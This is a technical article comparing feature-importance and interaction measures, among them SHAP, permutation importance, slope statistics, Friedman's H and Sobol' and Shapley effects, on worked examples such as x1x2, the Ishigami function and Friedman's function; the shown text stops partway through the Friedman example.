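With $x_2$ fixed, the variance of $x_1x_2$ over $x_1$ is $x_2^2$, which averages to 1. The total effect of each input is therefore 1, and its permutation importance is 2. The total effects add up to 2, twice the variance of the output, because the same term counts in full toward both inputs.

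The plain sum $x_1 + x_2$ is a useful comparison, since its two inputs act separately.

| Score (the same for both inputs) | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1+x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean slope | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of slope | 1 | 0 |
| Root-mean-square slope | 1 | 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 |

Permutation importance and root-mean-square slope are each the same for the two functions, so an analyst cannot determine from either score whether the inputs interact or act separately.

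Two checks that take little extra computation let permutation importance distinguish the product from $x_1 + x_2$. The first compares half the sum of the importances with the variance of the output, which are equal when there are no interactions. Both are 2 for $x_1 + x_2$, but for the product they are 2 and 1. The second shuffles both columns together, so that each row receives a pair of values from some other row. This raises the error by 4 for $x_1 + x_2$, which is the total from the two separate shuffles, but by only 2 for the product, which is the same as shuffling either input alone.

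The mean slope of 0 is what an irrelevant input would get. SHAP has a similar blind spot at single points. At $(0, 2)$ the output is 0 and both SHAP values are 0, yet the slope in $x_1$ is 2, and raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 would raise the output from 0 to 2. The SHAP values are correct, since the prediction equals the average prediction and neither input moves it away from there. But a reader who takes the zero to mean that $x_1$ doesn't matter for this case would be wrong. (With 100 random background rows, the software would return values of around 0.1 in size instead of exact zeros, because the background averages are not exactly zero.)

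Plotting the SHAP values of $x_1$ against $x_1$ reveals the interaction. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) calls this a SHAP dependence plot. Without interactions, the points would lie on a single curve. Here they form a fan around zero that widens as $x_1$ moves away from zero, because the SHAP value at a given $x_1$ also depends on $x_2$.

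### Is an equal split fair?

For $x_1x_2$, an equal split seems hard to dispute because the two inputs play identical roles. Lundberg and colleagues tested this intuition by showing 34 people a small decision tree for disease risk. The risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough, 0 otherwise, and 20 on average. When asked to divide the rise of 60 from the average to 80 between the two symptoms, more people chose an equal split than any other.

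Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, object that the split stays equal when the inputs play very different parts. In $x_1^{100}x_2$, with both inputs at 2 and a baseline of 0, Shapley's rule still gives each input half of the output. They prefer the answer of integrated gradients, a method that multiplies each input's distance from the baseline by its average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the case. It gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101. (For $x_1x_2$ it gives a half to each.)

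Their example has a weakness, because the share of 100/101 reflects the coding of the input as much as the function. If we record $u = x_1^{100}$ instead of $x_1$, the data contain the same information, but the function becomes $ux_2$ and integrated gradients gives each input half. Shapley's rule gives the same answer under either coding.

### The standard-deviation rule

Pizarroso and colleagues give a rule for reading the slopes. If the standard deviation of the slopes is well above zero, the input has a nonlinear relationship with the output. If it is near zero, the relationship is linear when the mean slope is not zero, and there is no relationship when the mean is zero.

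The rule labels $x_1$ nonlinear because its slopes have a standard deviation of 1, yet for any fixed $x_2$ the output is a straight line in $x_1$. In his thesis, Pizarroso Gonzalo justifies the rule by saying that the relation between input and output varies with the value of the input, but in the product the relation between $x_1$ and the output varies with $x_2$ instead.

No summary of the distribution of slopes in $x_1$ can distinguish the product, a pure interaction, from the parabola $g = x_1^2/2$. The parabola's slope in $x_1$ is $x_1$, which follows a standard normal distribution, as does the product's slope, $x_2$. The mean, standard deviation and α-curve of $x_1$ are therefore identical for both functions. Telling them apart requires knowing where the large slopes occur. The thesis includes a plot that colours each slope by the value of its input. This plot would separate the two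 cases, because the colours would run in order for the parabola and be thoroughly mixed for the product.

The rule is defensible if "linear" strictly means that the function is a constant times $x_1$ plus something that doesn't involve $x_1$, since the product fails that condition. But an analyst who is told the function is nonlinear will probably try a curve in $x_1$, which would be useless here. The best possible sum of a curve in $x_1$ and a curve in $x_2$ is the constant 0, which explains none of the variance, while a single product term explains all of it.

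### Detecting the interaction

The **mixed second derivative** is the rate at which the slope in one input changes as the other input changes:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2} = 1.$$

The mixed partial derivative, $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$, is zero everywhere exactly when a smooth function has no interaction involving both inputs. It is nonzero for the product, while the ordinary second derivative, $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1^2$, is 0, which confirms that $f$ is linear in $x_1$. For the parabola, the mixed derivative is 0 and the ordinary second derivative is nonzero. Together, the two derivatives distinguish an interaction from curvature in a single input, which the standard-deviation rule does not.

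Pizarroso Gonzalo averages the mixed derivative over the data. He interprets a positive mean as synergy between the inputs, a negative mean as antagonism, and a mean near zero as little or no interaction. But the mean can also be near zero when the inputs interact strongly. For example, the mixed derivative of $x_1^2x_2$ is $2x_1$, which averages to zero. Its root-mean-square, which he also describes, is 2, which shows the interaction.

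Second derivatives can't measure interactions in decision trees or ReLU networks. A ReLU network can approximate $x_1x_2$ closely, but it is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Finite differences work for any model. Going from $(1,1)$ to $(2,2)$ raises the product from 1 to 4. Raising either input alone adds 1, so the remaining 1 of the total increase of 3 comes from raising both together.

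**SHAP interaction values**, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, apply the same idea to the average predictions $v(S)$:

$$\Phi_{jk}(x) = \sum_{S \not\ni j,k} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-2)!}{2\,(p-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{j,k\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S\cup\{k\}) + v(S)\big].$$

With two inputs, the only possible $S$ is the empty set, with weight 1/2. The average prediction is $x_1x_2$ when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so the bracket is $x_1x_2$. This gives $\Phi_{12} = \Phi_{21} = x_1x_2/2$, and the interaction of the pair is their sum, $x_1x_2$. Lundberg and colleagues define an input's main effect as its SHAP value minus its interaction values. Here the main effect is $x_1x_2/2 - x_1x_2/2 = 0$, as it should be. The interaction values are also zero at $(0,2)$, so one needs to average their absolute values over many cases. For tree models, computing them takes about as long as running Tree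 SHAP once for every input.

**Friedman's H statistic**, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed in 2008, gives one number per pair. It uses partial dependence functions. $F_j$ is the average prediction with input $j$ fixed and the other inputs drawn from the data, minus the overall average, and $F_{jk}$ is the same with two inputs fixed. Then

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_n \big[F_{jk}(x_j^{(n)},x_k^{(n)}) - F_j(x_j^{(n)}) - F_k(x_k^{(n)})\big]^2}{\sum_n F_{jk}(x_j^{(n)},x_k^{(n)})^2}.$$

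This is the share of the pair's joint effect that the two separate effects can't account for. For the product, $F_1$ and $F_2$ are zero and $F_{12} = x_1x_2$, so $H = 1$, the highest possible value for a pair of independent inputs.

All three measures detect the interaction in $x_1x_2$, but they come apart on slightly harder functions of independent standard normal inputs:

| Function | Mean mixed derivative | Root-mean-square mixed derivative | SHAP interaction of inputs 1 and 2 | $H_{12}$ |
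|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 | $x_1x_2$ | 1 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | 0 | 2 | $(x_1^2-1)x_2$ | 0.82 |
| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 0 | 1 | $\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$ | 0/0 |

The last row includes a third input, and the form of the interaction between inputs 1 and 2 depends on that input's value. Partial dependence averages over those values, as *Function Trees* (2024) explains. For $x_1x_2x_3$ the average is zero, so $H_{12}$ is zero divided by zero, and on real samples it would be an arbitrary number.

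SHAP interaction values do respond to the three-way product, but they also produce main effects that the function doesn't have. Each input's SHAP value is $x_1x_2x_3/3$ and each of its two interaction values is $x_1x_2x_3/4$, which leaves a main effect of $-x_1x_2x_3/6$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe an alternative, the Shapley–Taylor index, that avoids this. When computed up to pairs, it assigns a third of the three-way term to each pair and nothing to single inputs. They also show that Integrated Hessians, an interaction method based on second derivatives, is wrong even for $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero, because it assigns half of the product to the pair and a quarter to each input alone.

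$H$ is also a relative measure. In $10x_3 + 0.01x_1x_2$, the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ has $H = 1$, although it accounts for a millionth of the output's variance.

### Moving the mean of one input

The product is a pure interaction only because both inputs average zero. Suppose $x_2$ has mean $\mu$ instead, with variance 1 as before. Averaging over $x_2$ now gives $\mu x_1$, so a main effect of $x_1$ appears:

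$$x_1x_2 = \underbrace{\mu x_1}_{\text{main effect}} + \underbrace{x_1(x_2-\mu)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

The main effect has variance $\mu^2$ and the interaction has variance 1. Since $x_1$ still averages zero, $x_2$ has no main effect.

| Mean of $x_2$ | Main effect of $x_1$ | Interaction's share of variance | Permutation importance of $x_1$ | Permutation importance of $x_2$ | $H$ | Mixed derivative |
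|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | $x_1$ | 50% | 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 3 | $3x_1$ | 10% | 20 | 2 | 0.32 | 1 |

The function and its mixed derivative are the same in every row, but the data differ, and the SHAP values change with the data. At the point $(1, 3)$ the output is 3. Suppose $x_1$ averages 0 in the background data. If $x_2$ also averages 0, each input gets 1.5. If $x_2$ averages 3, $x_1$ gets all 3 and $x_2$ gets nothing, because $x_2$ is at its average. The fever-and-cough tree is also a product, 80 times two on/off inputs, but if each input is on half the time, two thirds of the tree's variance comes from main effects.

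Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, point out the same ambiguity in the coefficients of regression models with a product term. For any numbers $s$ and $t$,

$$x_1x_2 = (x_1-s)(x_2-t) + t\,x_1 + s\,x_2 - st,$$

so one can move part of a product into the main effects, or the other way round, without changing any prediction. The model $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ has two main effects and a product, and with independent standard normal inputs the product accounts for a third of the variance. Setting $s = t = -1$ turns the same model into $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$, in which the main effects have vanished and the product seems to do everything.

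The choice of centre affects how much of the function counts as interaction, but not whether two inputs interact. *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection* (2016) proves that shifting and rescaling the inputs of a model with product terms only rescales the interaction coefficients, so none of them becomes zero or stops being zero, whereas main effects can appear and disappear.

For regression coefficients, the centre is the point where every column is zero. Subtracting each column's mean before fitting makes the coefficients agree with Hoeffding's main effects if the inputs are independent. SHAP values, permutation importance and $H$ don't need this step, because they average over the data and so measure from its mean however the inputs are coded. Their results still depend on which data one averages over, and Lengerich and colleagues conclude that effects are meaningful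 only with respect to a data distribution. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's definition uses a single baseline case instead of the mean. It requires a pure interaction to be zero whenever any of its inputs is at its baseline, so $x_1x_2$ is pure for a baseline of $(0,0)$ but not for $(0,3)$.

Whether the inputs interact can also depend on the scale of the output. Pizarroso Gonzalo notes that taking logarithms turns $y = x_1x_2$ into $\log y = \log x_1 + \log x_2$, which has no interaction. This works only for positive inputs. If the inputs take both signs, no reversible change of the output's scale can remove the interaction, because $x_1$ has no effect when $x_2 = 0$ but does otherwise.

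To find interactions that remain after such changes of scale, he uses a measure that Alfaya and colleagues proposed in 2023. At each point, it can be rearranged into the mixed second derivative of the logarithm of the ratio of the two slopes. For $x_1x_2$ the ratio is $x_2/x_1$, its logarithm splits into two one-input terms, and the measure is zero. He trained one network on $(x_1+2)(x_2+2)$ and another on the same function plus $x_1^2$, with inputs between −1 and 1 and a little noise. The measure, summed over the square, was 1.03 for the first network and 16.02 for the second. The exact value is 0 for the first function and infinite for the second, whose slope in $x_1$ is zero along a line that crosses the square. The second network's value is finite only because the calculation adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so its size means little, though the contrast between the two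 networks seems real.

### A benchmark with an undetectable interaction

An interaction in the formula is no guarantee of an interaction in the data. Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, drew 16 inputs uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 and computed

$$y = \prod_{i=1}^{16}x_i + \sum_{i=1}^{16}x_i^2 + 0.05\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. On paper this combines a 16-way interaction with 16 nonlinear main effects.

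The product can never exceed $0.5^{16} \approx 0.000015$ in size, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, more than 3,000 times as large. Typical values of the product are far smaller, with a standard deviation of $(1/12)^8$, or about two billionths. Even someone who knew the exact form of the product would need nearly two quadrillion rows to distinguish it from noise at the usual two standard errors, so in practice the function is a sum of 16 parabolas.

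Wang and colleagues used the data to check that their networks, which compute SHAP values as part of each prediction, lose little accuracy through their restricted structure. Their shallow network had an average loss of 0.00311, compared with 0.00393 and 0.00662 for two ordinary networks. But the shallow network is a sum of pieces that usually take only two to four inputs each, so it could not have represented a 16-way product. A purely additive model, with no interactions, reached 0.00336. If the loss is mean squared error, as its size suggests, noise accounts for 0.0025 of each figure. The comparison can show how well each model fits parabolas, but it doesn't test how well they capture interactions.

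Scaling up the inputs would not fix the design. If each input were uniform with variance 1, the product would also have variance 1, but nearly all of it would come from a few extreme rows, and a typical value would be below 0.001. Multiplying fewer inputs would help. The product of two of the original inputs has a standard deviation of 1/12, or 0.083, which is larger than that of the noise. The product of three has a standard deviation of 0.024, about half that of the noise. The designer of a synthetic benchmark can calculate each term's variance this way before training a model.

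## The Ishigami function: three methods, three rankings

The inputs of $x_1x_2$ play identical roles, so every method ties them and no ranking can go wrong. Rankings come apart once an interaction sits beside main effects of different sizes, as in

$$f = (1 + 0.1\,x_3^4)\sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2,$$

with the three inputs independent and uniform on $(-\pi, \pi)$. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) traces this formula to a 1990 paper by Ishigami and Homma. It is a standard test in sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a computer model's inputs carries over to its output. Most comparisons of methods in that field include it, according to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Stochastic Computer Models with joint metamodels* (2008), and papers such as *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) still do.

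The input $x_3$ affects only the amplitude of the sine wave in $x_1$, which grows from 1 when $x_3 = 0$ to 10.7 at either end of the range of $x_3$. Where $\sin x_1 = 0$, changing $x_3$ does not change the output.

### Main effects and the one interaction

Over the range, $\sin x_1$ averages 0, $\sin^2 x_1$ and $\sin^2 x_2$ average 1/2, and $x_3^4$ averages $\pi^4/5 \approx 19.48$. The average output is therefore 3.5. Fixing one input at a time and averaging over the others gives the main effects, and what remains is the interaction:

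$$f_1 = \Big(1 + \tfrac{\pi^4}{50}\Big)\sin x_1 \approx 2.95\sin x_1, \qquad f_2 = 7\sin^2x_2 - 3.5 = -3.5\cos 2x_2,$$

$$f_3 = 0, \qquad f_{13} = 0.1\Big(x_3^4 - \tfrac{\pi^4}{5}\Big)\sin x_1.$$

Their variances are 4.35 for $f_1$, 6.125 for $f_2$ and 3.37 for $f_{13}$, which add up to an output variance of 13.84. The main effects of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 31.4%, 44.2% and 0% of that total. Their total effects, which include the interaction, are 55.8%, 44.2% and 24.4%.

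Published values agree. *Calculations of Sobol indices for the Gaussian process metamodel* (2008) gives 0.3139, 0.4424 and 0 for the main effects, and Lamboni's *Integral equalities and inequalities* (2019) gives 0.558, 0.442 and 0.244 for the total effects.

An analyst who screened inputs by main effect alone would discard $x_3$, and would then have no way of explaining 24.4% of the variance.

### The scores

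**Slopes.** Differentiating the formula gives

$$s_1 = (1 + 0.1x_3^4)\cos x_1, \qquad s_2 = 7\sin 2x_2, \qquad s_3 = 0.4\,x_3^3\sin x_1.$$

All three partial derivatives average zero. Computing their mean squares requires the averages of $x_3^6$, which is $\pi^6/7$, and of $x_3^8$, which is $\pi^8/9$. The mean squares are 7.72 for $x_1$, 24.5 for $x_2$ and 10.99 for $x_3$, with square roots 2.78, 4.95 and 3.31.

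**SHAP.** Each input gets its main effect plus half of the interaction it takes part in:

$$\phi_1 = (1.97 + 0.05x_3^4)\sin x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = -3.5\cos 2x_2, \qquad \phi_3 = 0.05\,(x_3^4 - 19.48)\sin x_1.$$

The absolute value of a sine or cosine averages $2/\pi$ over whole periods. The bracket in $\phi_1$ is always positive and averages 2.95, so the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ is $2.95 \times 2/\pi = 1.88$. For $x_2$ it is $3.5 \times 2/\pi = 2.23$. The average distance of $x_3^4$ from its mean is 20.85, so the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_3$ is $0.05 \times 20.85 \times 2/\pi = 0.66$.

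**Permutation importance.** Permutation importance is twice the total effect, which gives 15.4 for $x_1$, 12.3 for $x_2$ and 6.7 for $x_3$. The value for $x_3$ also follows directly from the function. Shuffling replaces $x_3$ with an independent draw $x_3'$ and changes the output by $0.1(x_3'^4 - x_3^4)\sin x_1$. The mean square of this change is $0.01 \times \frac12 \times 2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_3^4) = 6.7$.

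| Input | Root-mean-square slope | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation importance | Main effect, share of variance | Total effect, share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.78 | 1.88 | 15.4 | 31.4% | 55.8% |
| $x_2$ | 4.95 | 2.23 | 12.3 | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| $x_3$ | 3.31 | 0.66 | 6.7 | 0% | 24.4% |
| Ranking | $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | $x_1, x_2, x_3$ |

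These are exact scores of the generating function, not of a fitted model. Even with no noise and no correlation between inputs, the three methods produce three different rankings.

### Why the slopes put $x_3$ above $x_1$

The slope in $x_3$ grows with the cube of $x_3$ and reaches 12.4 at the ends of the range. The outermost tenth of the range, where $|x_3| > 0.9\pi$, accounts for 52% of the mean squared slope, while the middle half accounts for less than 1%.

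A steep stretch of the function adds variance by separating the outputs of cases on one side of it from those on the other. Near the end of an input's range it adds little, because few cases lie beyond it. The mean squared slope, however, gives a steep stretch the same weight wherever it lies.

The lead of $x_2$ also comes partly from the frequency of its curve. A sine curve that completes $k$ waves across the range $(-\pi, \pi)$ has a mean squared slope of $k^2$ times its variance. The curve in $x_1$ completes one wave, so its mean squared slope equals its total effect, 7.72. The curve in $x_2$ completes two, so its mean squared slope is four times its total effect. For $x_3$, the ratio of mean squared slope to total effect is 3.26. Dividing the mean squared slopes by these ratios would give the ranking by total effect, but finding the ratios requires knowing the total effects.

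### Why permutation importance puts $x_1$ above $x_2$

Permutation importance ranks $x_1$ first, with a score of 15.4, because shuffling $x_1$ destroys both its main effect, which contributes 8.7, and its interaction with $x_3$, which contributes 6.7. The score for $x_2$ is 12.3, all from its main effect, and the score for $x_3$ is 6.7, all from the interaction.

SHAP gives $x_1$ only half of its interaction with $x_3$, but this does not explain the different SHAP ranking, because the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_1$ is the same whatever share it receives. If $x_1$ received the entire interaction, its attribution would be $(1 + 0.1x_3^4)\sin x_1$. If it received none, its attribution would be $2.95\sin x_1$. In each case the multiplier of $\sin x_1$ is positive and averages 2.95, so the mean absolute value is 1.88. The interaction makes the SHAP values of $x_1$ larger in size in some rows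 and smaller in others, and these changes cancel in the average.

Halving the interaction does decide the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ if one averages squared SHAP values instead of absolute ones. The root-mean-square SHAP value is 2.28 for $x_1$ and 2.47 for $x_2$, but crediting $x_1$ with the full interaction would raise its value to 2.78 and put it first. The reversal between SHAP and permutation importance therefore has two causes, splitting the interaction and averaging absolute values, and either one is enough to produce it here. Halving does lower the mean absolute SHAP value of $x_3$, which full credit would double to 1.33, but $x_3$ would still be last.

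At a single point the methods can disagree more sharply. At $x_1 = \pi/2$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = \pi$, the output is 10.74, which is 7.24 above its average. The SHAP values divide this difference into 6.84, −3.5 and 3.90, while the partial derivatives are 0, 0 and 12.4. The variable $x_1$ has the largest SHAP value but a partial derivative of zero, because $\sin x_1$ peaks at $\pi/2$.

Which input is most important depends on the decision. If only one input can be measured, $x_2$ is the best choice, because knowing it removes 44% of the variance, compared with 31% for $x_1$. If one of the three must be given up, $x_1$ is the worst to lose, because 56% of the variance is then left unexplained. The permutation ranking is right only for the second decision. The slope ranking is right for neither, but it does show which input's small measurement errors would disturb the output most, if the errors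 are equally large for all three.

### The inequality between slopes and total effects

Slopes and total effects do have a firm connection, but it runs in one direction. Sobol' and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved that for independent inputs

$$T_j \le C_j\,\mathrm{RMS}_j^2,$$

where $C_j$ depends only on the distribution of input $j$. They treated inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1, for which $C_j = 1/\pi^2$, and normal inputs, for which $C_j$ is the variance of the input.

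The proof uses $u$, the sum of all the terms of $f$ that involve $x_j$. The other terms do not depend on $x_j$, so $u$ has the same slope in $x_j$ as $f$. With the other inputs fixed, $u$ averages zero over $x_j$, so by the Poincaré inequality the average of $u^2$ is at most $C_j$ times the average of the squared slope of $u$ in $x_j$. Averaging over the other inputs gives $T_j \le C_j\,\mathrm{RMS}_j^2$.

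*Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) lists $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$ as the best possible constant for an input uniform on $(a, b)$. On $(-\pi, \pi)$ it is $(2\pi)^2/\pi^2 = 4$. The function $\sin(x/2)$, which completes half a wave across this range, attains equality because its variance, 1/2, is 4 times its mean squared slope, 1/8.

With standard normal inputs the constant is 1, and a straight line attains equality. This explains the tie in the cube-root function, where $X_1^2$ and $2X_2$ both had a root-mean-square slope of 2. The inequality therefore limits each total effect to 4. The total effect of $X_2$ equals this limit, while that of $X_1$ is only 2.

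For $x_3$ in the Ishigami function, the inequality gives $T_3 \le 4 \times 10.99 = 43.9$. The variance of the whole output is only 13.84, so the upper bound on the share of $x_3$ is 317%, when no share can exceed 100%. The true figure is 24.4%. The bounds for the other two inputs are just as empty:

| Input | Mean squared slope | Total effect | Upper bound on share of variance | Weighted upper bound | True share |
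|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 7.72 | 7.72 | 223% | 168% | 55.8% |
| $x_2$ | 24.5 | 6.13 | 708% | 591% | 44.2% |
| $x_3$ | 10.99 | 3.37 | 317% | 87% | 24.4% |

Kucherenko and Iooss also describe lower bounds that use slopes together with the function's values at the ends of the range. Both are zero for $x_3$. One depends on the difference between the outputs at the two ends, which is zero because $x_3^4$ is the same at $-\pi$ and $\pi$. The other averages over $x_1$, which cancels the effect of $x_3$. From the slopes, the share of $x_3$ can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 317%.

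#### What small and large slopes imply

A small root-mean-square slope guarantees a small total effect. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, suggest dropping an input if the upper bound on its total effect is below about 5% of the variance. No input of the Ishigami function meets that rule, which would require a root-mean-square slope below 0.42. If the coefficient of $x_3^4$ were 0.005 instead of 0.1, the upper bound for $x_3$ would be 1.6%, and one could safely fix $x_3$ at a constant without computing its total effect, which would be 0.13%.

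An input can have a large slope but contribute almost nothing to the output's variance. If we add $0.01\sin(1000x_4)$ to the Ishigami function, with $x_4$ on the same range as the other inputs, $x_4$ has a root-mean-square slope of 7.07 and ranks first by this measure, but it accounts for less than 0.001% of the variance.

Sobol' and Kucherenko give a less extreme example with four inputs between 0 and 1:

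$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\big(x_i - \tfrac12\big) + 50\,\big(x_1 - \tfrac12\big)\big(x_2 - \tfrac12\big)^5.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same total effect, 28.9% of the variance, but their mean squared slopes are 1.22 and 3.26. The value for $x_2$ is larger than those of the other three inputs combined because the fifth power, like $x_3^4$ in the Ishigami function, is nearly flat in the middle of the range and steep at the ends.

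A loose bound can still rank the inputs correctly. For the g-function, another standard test, Sobol' and Kucherenko found that the mean squared slope is 48 times the total effect for every input, so the ranking is right although the bound is far too high. The ranking fails when this ratio differs between inputs, as it does for the Ishigami function. Kucherenko and Iooss expect the two rankings to be similar only for linear or nearly linear functions. Sudret and Mai (2014), in *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions*, found that the ratio also varied on two larger test functions, with 20 and 15 inputs. The bound was close to the total effect for unimportant inputs and increasingly loose for influential ones.

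#### Other distributions, gaps and jumps

*Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended the inequality to a wide class of continuous distributions. Its flood model shows that the constant can affect the ranking of inputs. The inputs include a river's flow rate, in cubic metres per second, and several heights in metres. The flow rate's raw mean squared slope was about a millionth, so it seemed irrelevant, but it had the largest total effect, 35% of the variance. The paper called the ranking by raw slopes "obviously wrong". Multiplying each mean squared slope by its constant removes the units, and the four inputs with the highest bounds were then the four with the largest total effects. In the Ishigami function all inputs have the same range and the same constant, so this correction does not change the ranking.

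The inequality also requires an input range without gaps and a function without jumps. Roustant and colleagues give the example of an input distributed uniformly over $(0,1)$ and $(2,3)$. A function that is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second has zero slope at every possible value of the input, yet its output varies. Decision trees have a similar problem because they are flat between jumps, so applying the inequality to them would wrongly imply that every input is irrelevant.

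#### Discounting the ends of the range

Because the plain bounds can be too large to use, several authors have tried weighting the squared slopes by position. Lamboni's 2019 version multiplies each squared slope by

$$\frac{F(x)\,(1 - F(x))}{2\rho(x)^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the input and $F(x)$ is the proportion of cases below $x$. On $(-\pi, \pi)$ this weight is $(\pi^2 - x^2)/2$. It is largest in the middle and falls to zero at the ends, which is the discount that the slopes of $x_3$ lack.

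With these weights, the bound for $x_3$ falls from 317% to 87%, as the table above shows, while those for $x_1$ and $x_2$ fall by much less. The order becomes $x_2, x_1, x_3$, which still differs from the order of the total effects because the weights don't correct for the extra wave in $x_2$. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) covers such weights for single inputs, and *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) covers them for joint distributions.

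### Shapley effects

The total effects of the three inputs add up to 124% of the variance because they count the interaction twice, while the main effects add up to 76% because they leave it out. In 2014 Art Owen proposed dividing the variance by Shapley's rule instead, as *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) recounts. The players are still the inputs, but the payoff of a subset $S$ is the variance that its inputs explain on their own, $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])$. Song, Nelson and Staum developed the idea in 2016 under the name Shapley effects.

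*A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) notes that the Shapley effects are the same if the payoff is instead defined as the subset's total effect, which includes its interactions with inputs outside it. Each Shapley effect lies between its input's main effect and total effect when the inputs are independent, and the effects add up to the output variance, as *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) points out.

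With independent inputs, each interaction's variance splits equally among the inputs involved. In the Ishigami function, $x_1$ gets $4.35 + 3.37/2 = 6.03$ (43.6% of the total), $x_2$ gets 6.125 (44.2%) and $x_3$ gets 1.69 (12.2%). The order is the same as for SHAP, but $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal.

Shapley effects divide the variance of the predictions among the inputs, and SHAP values divide a single prediction by the same rule. When the inputs are independent, an input's Shapley effect equals the covariance between its SHAP value and the prediction. The terms of the function are uncorrelated, so the covariance of $\tfrac12 f_{13}$ with $f$ is half the variance of $f_{13}$, which is the share that $x_1$ should receive. The variance of the SHAP value would give $x_1$ only a quarter of the interaction's variance and $x_3$ another quarter, because each SHAP value contains half of $f_{13}$.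 The remaining half lies in the covariance between the two SHAP values. Anyone who already has SHAP values for such data can therefore compute Shapley effects with almost no extra computation. Computing them from scratch requires summing over all subsets of inputs, and *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) stresses how much computation this takes.

### The derivative-based Shapley value

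Duan and Ökten (2023), in *Derivative-Based Shapley Value for Global Sensitivity Analysis and Machine Learning Explainability*, tried to avoid that cost by building the payoff from slopes. The payoff of a subset is the sum of its inputs' mean squared slopes, plus a cross term $|\mathbb{E}[s_is_j]|$ for each pair of inputs in it. Shapley's rule splits each cross term equally, which gives

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}[s_i^2] + \tfrac12\sum_{j \ne i}\big|\mathbb{E}[s_is_j]\big|.$$

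The method no longer requires a sum over subsets. In a test on Boston housing prices with a support vector model, it took 6.8 seconds, while Kernel SHAP took about an hour.

They also say that the cross terms capture interactions between pairs of inputs. In the Ishigami function they capture nothing. The product $s_1s_3$ contains $\sin x_1\cos x_1$, which averages zero, and the other two products average zero as well. The score reduces to the mean squared slope, and the order is again $x_2, x_3, x_1$:

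| Input | Main effect | Total effect | Shapley effect | Derivative-based Shapley value, as a share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 31.4% | 55.8% | 43.6% | 17.9% |
| $x_2$ | 44.2% | 44.2% | 44.2% | 56.7% |
| $x_3$ | 0% | 24.4% | 12.2% | 25.4% |
| Sum | 75.6% | 124.4% | 100% | 100% |

Simpler functions show that this result does not depend on the sine waves. For $x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction, both slopes are 1, so the cross term is 1 and each input scores 1.5. For $x_1x_2$ with standard normal inputs, a pure interaction, the slopes are $x_2$ and $x_1$, their product averages zero, and each input scores 1. The cross term is a product of two first derivatives, so it measures whether the output tends to rise or fall with both inputs at the same points, which need not involve interaction. Duan and Ökten found that several inputs of an Ebola model scored much higher with their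 method than with a score based on squared slopes alone. They attributed the difference to interactions, but it could just as well come from inputs that act separately.

The mixed second derivative does detect the interaction. In the Ishigami function it is $0.4x_3^3\cos x_1$ for the pair $(x_1, x_3)$, with a mean square of 10.99, and zero everywhere for the other two pairs. But its size is no better a guide to variance than the slope was. Kucherenko and Iooss give the corresponding inequality for pairs, in which the product of the two constants is 16 here. The resulting upper bound is 1,270% of the output variance, while the interaction's true share is 24.4%.

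## Friedman's function and what changes when the model is trained

The scores of the Ishigami function came straight from its formula, but an analyst normally has only a trained model. To see what training changes, it helps to take a function that many people have trained models on. Jerome Friedman, co-author of the $H$ statistic, published one in 1991 to test a new regression method:

$$y = 10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20\big(x_3-\tfrac12\big)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5 + \varepsilon.$$

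The ten inputs are independent and uniform on $(0, 1)$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is standard normal. Inputs $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ do not appear in the formula, so they are irrelevant.

### The exact scores

The slope in $x_3$ is $40(x_3 - \tfrac12)$. Its mean square is $1600/12 \approx 133$, so the root-mean-square slope is 11.5. The slopes in $x_4$ and $x_5$ are constant, at 10 and 5.

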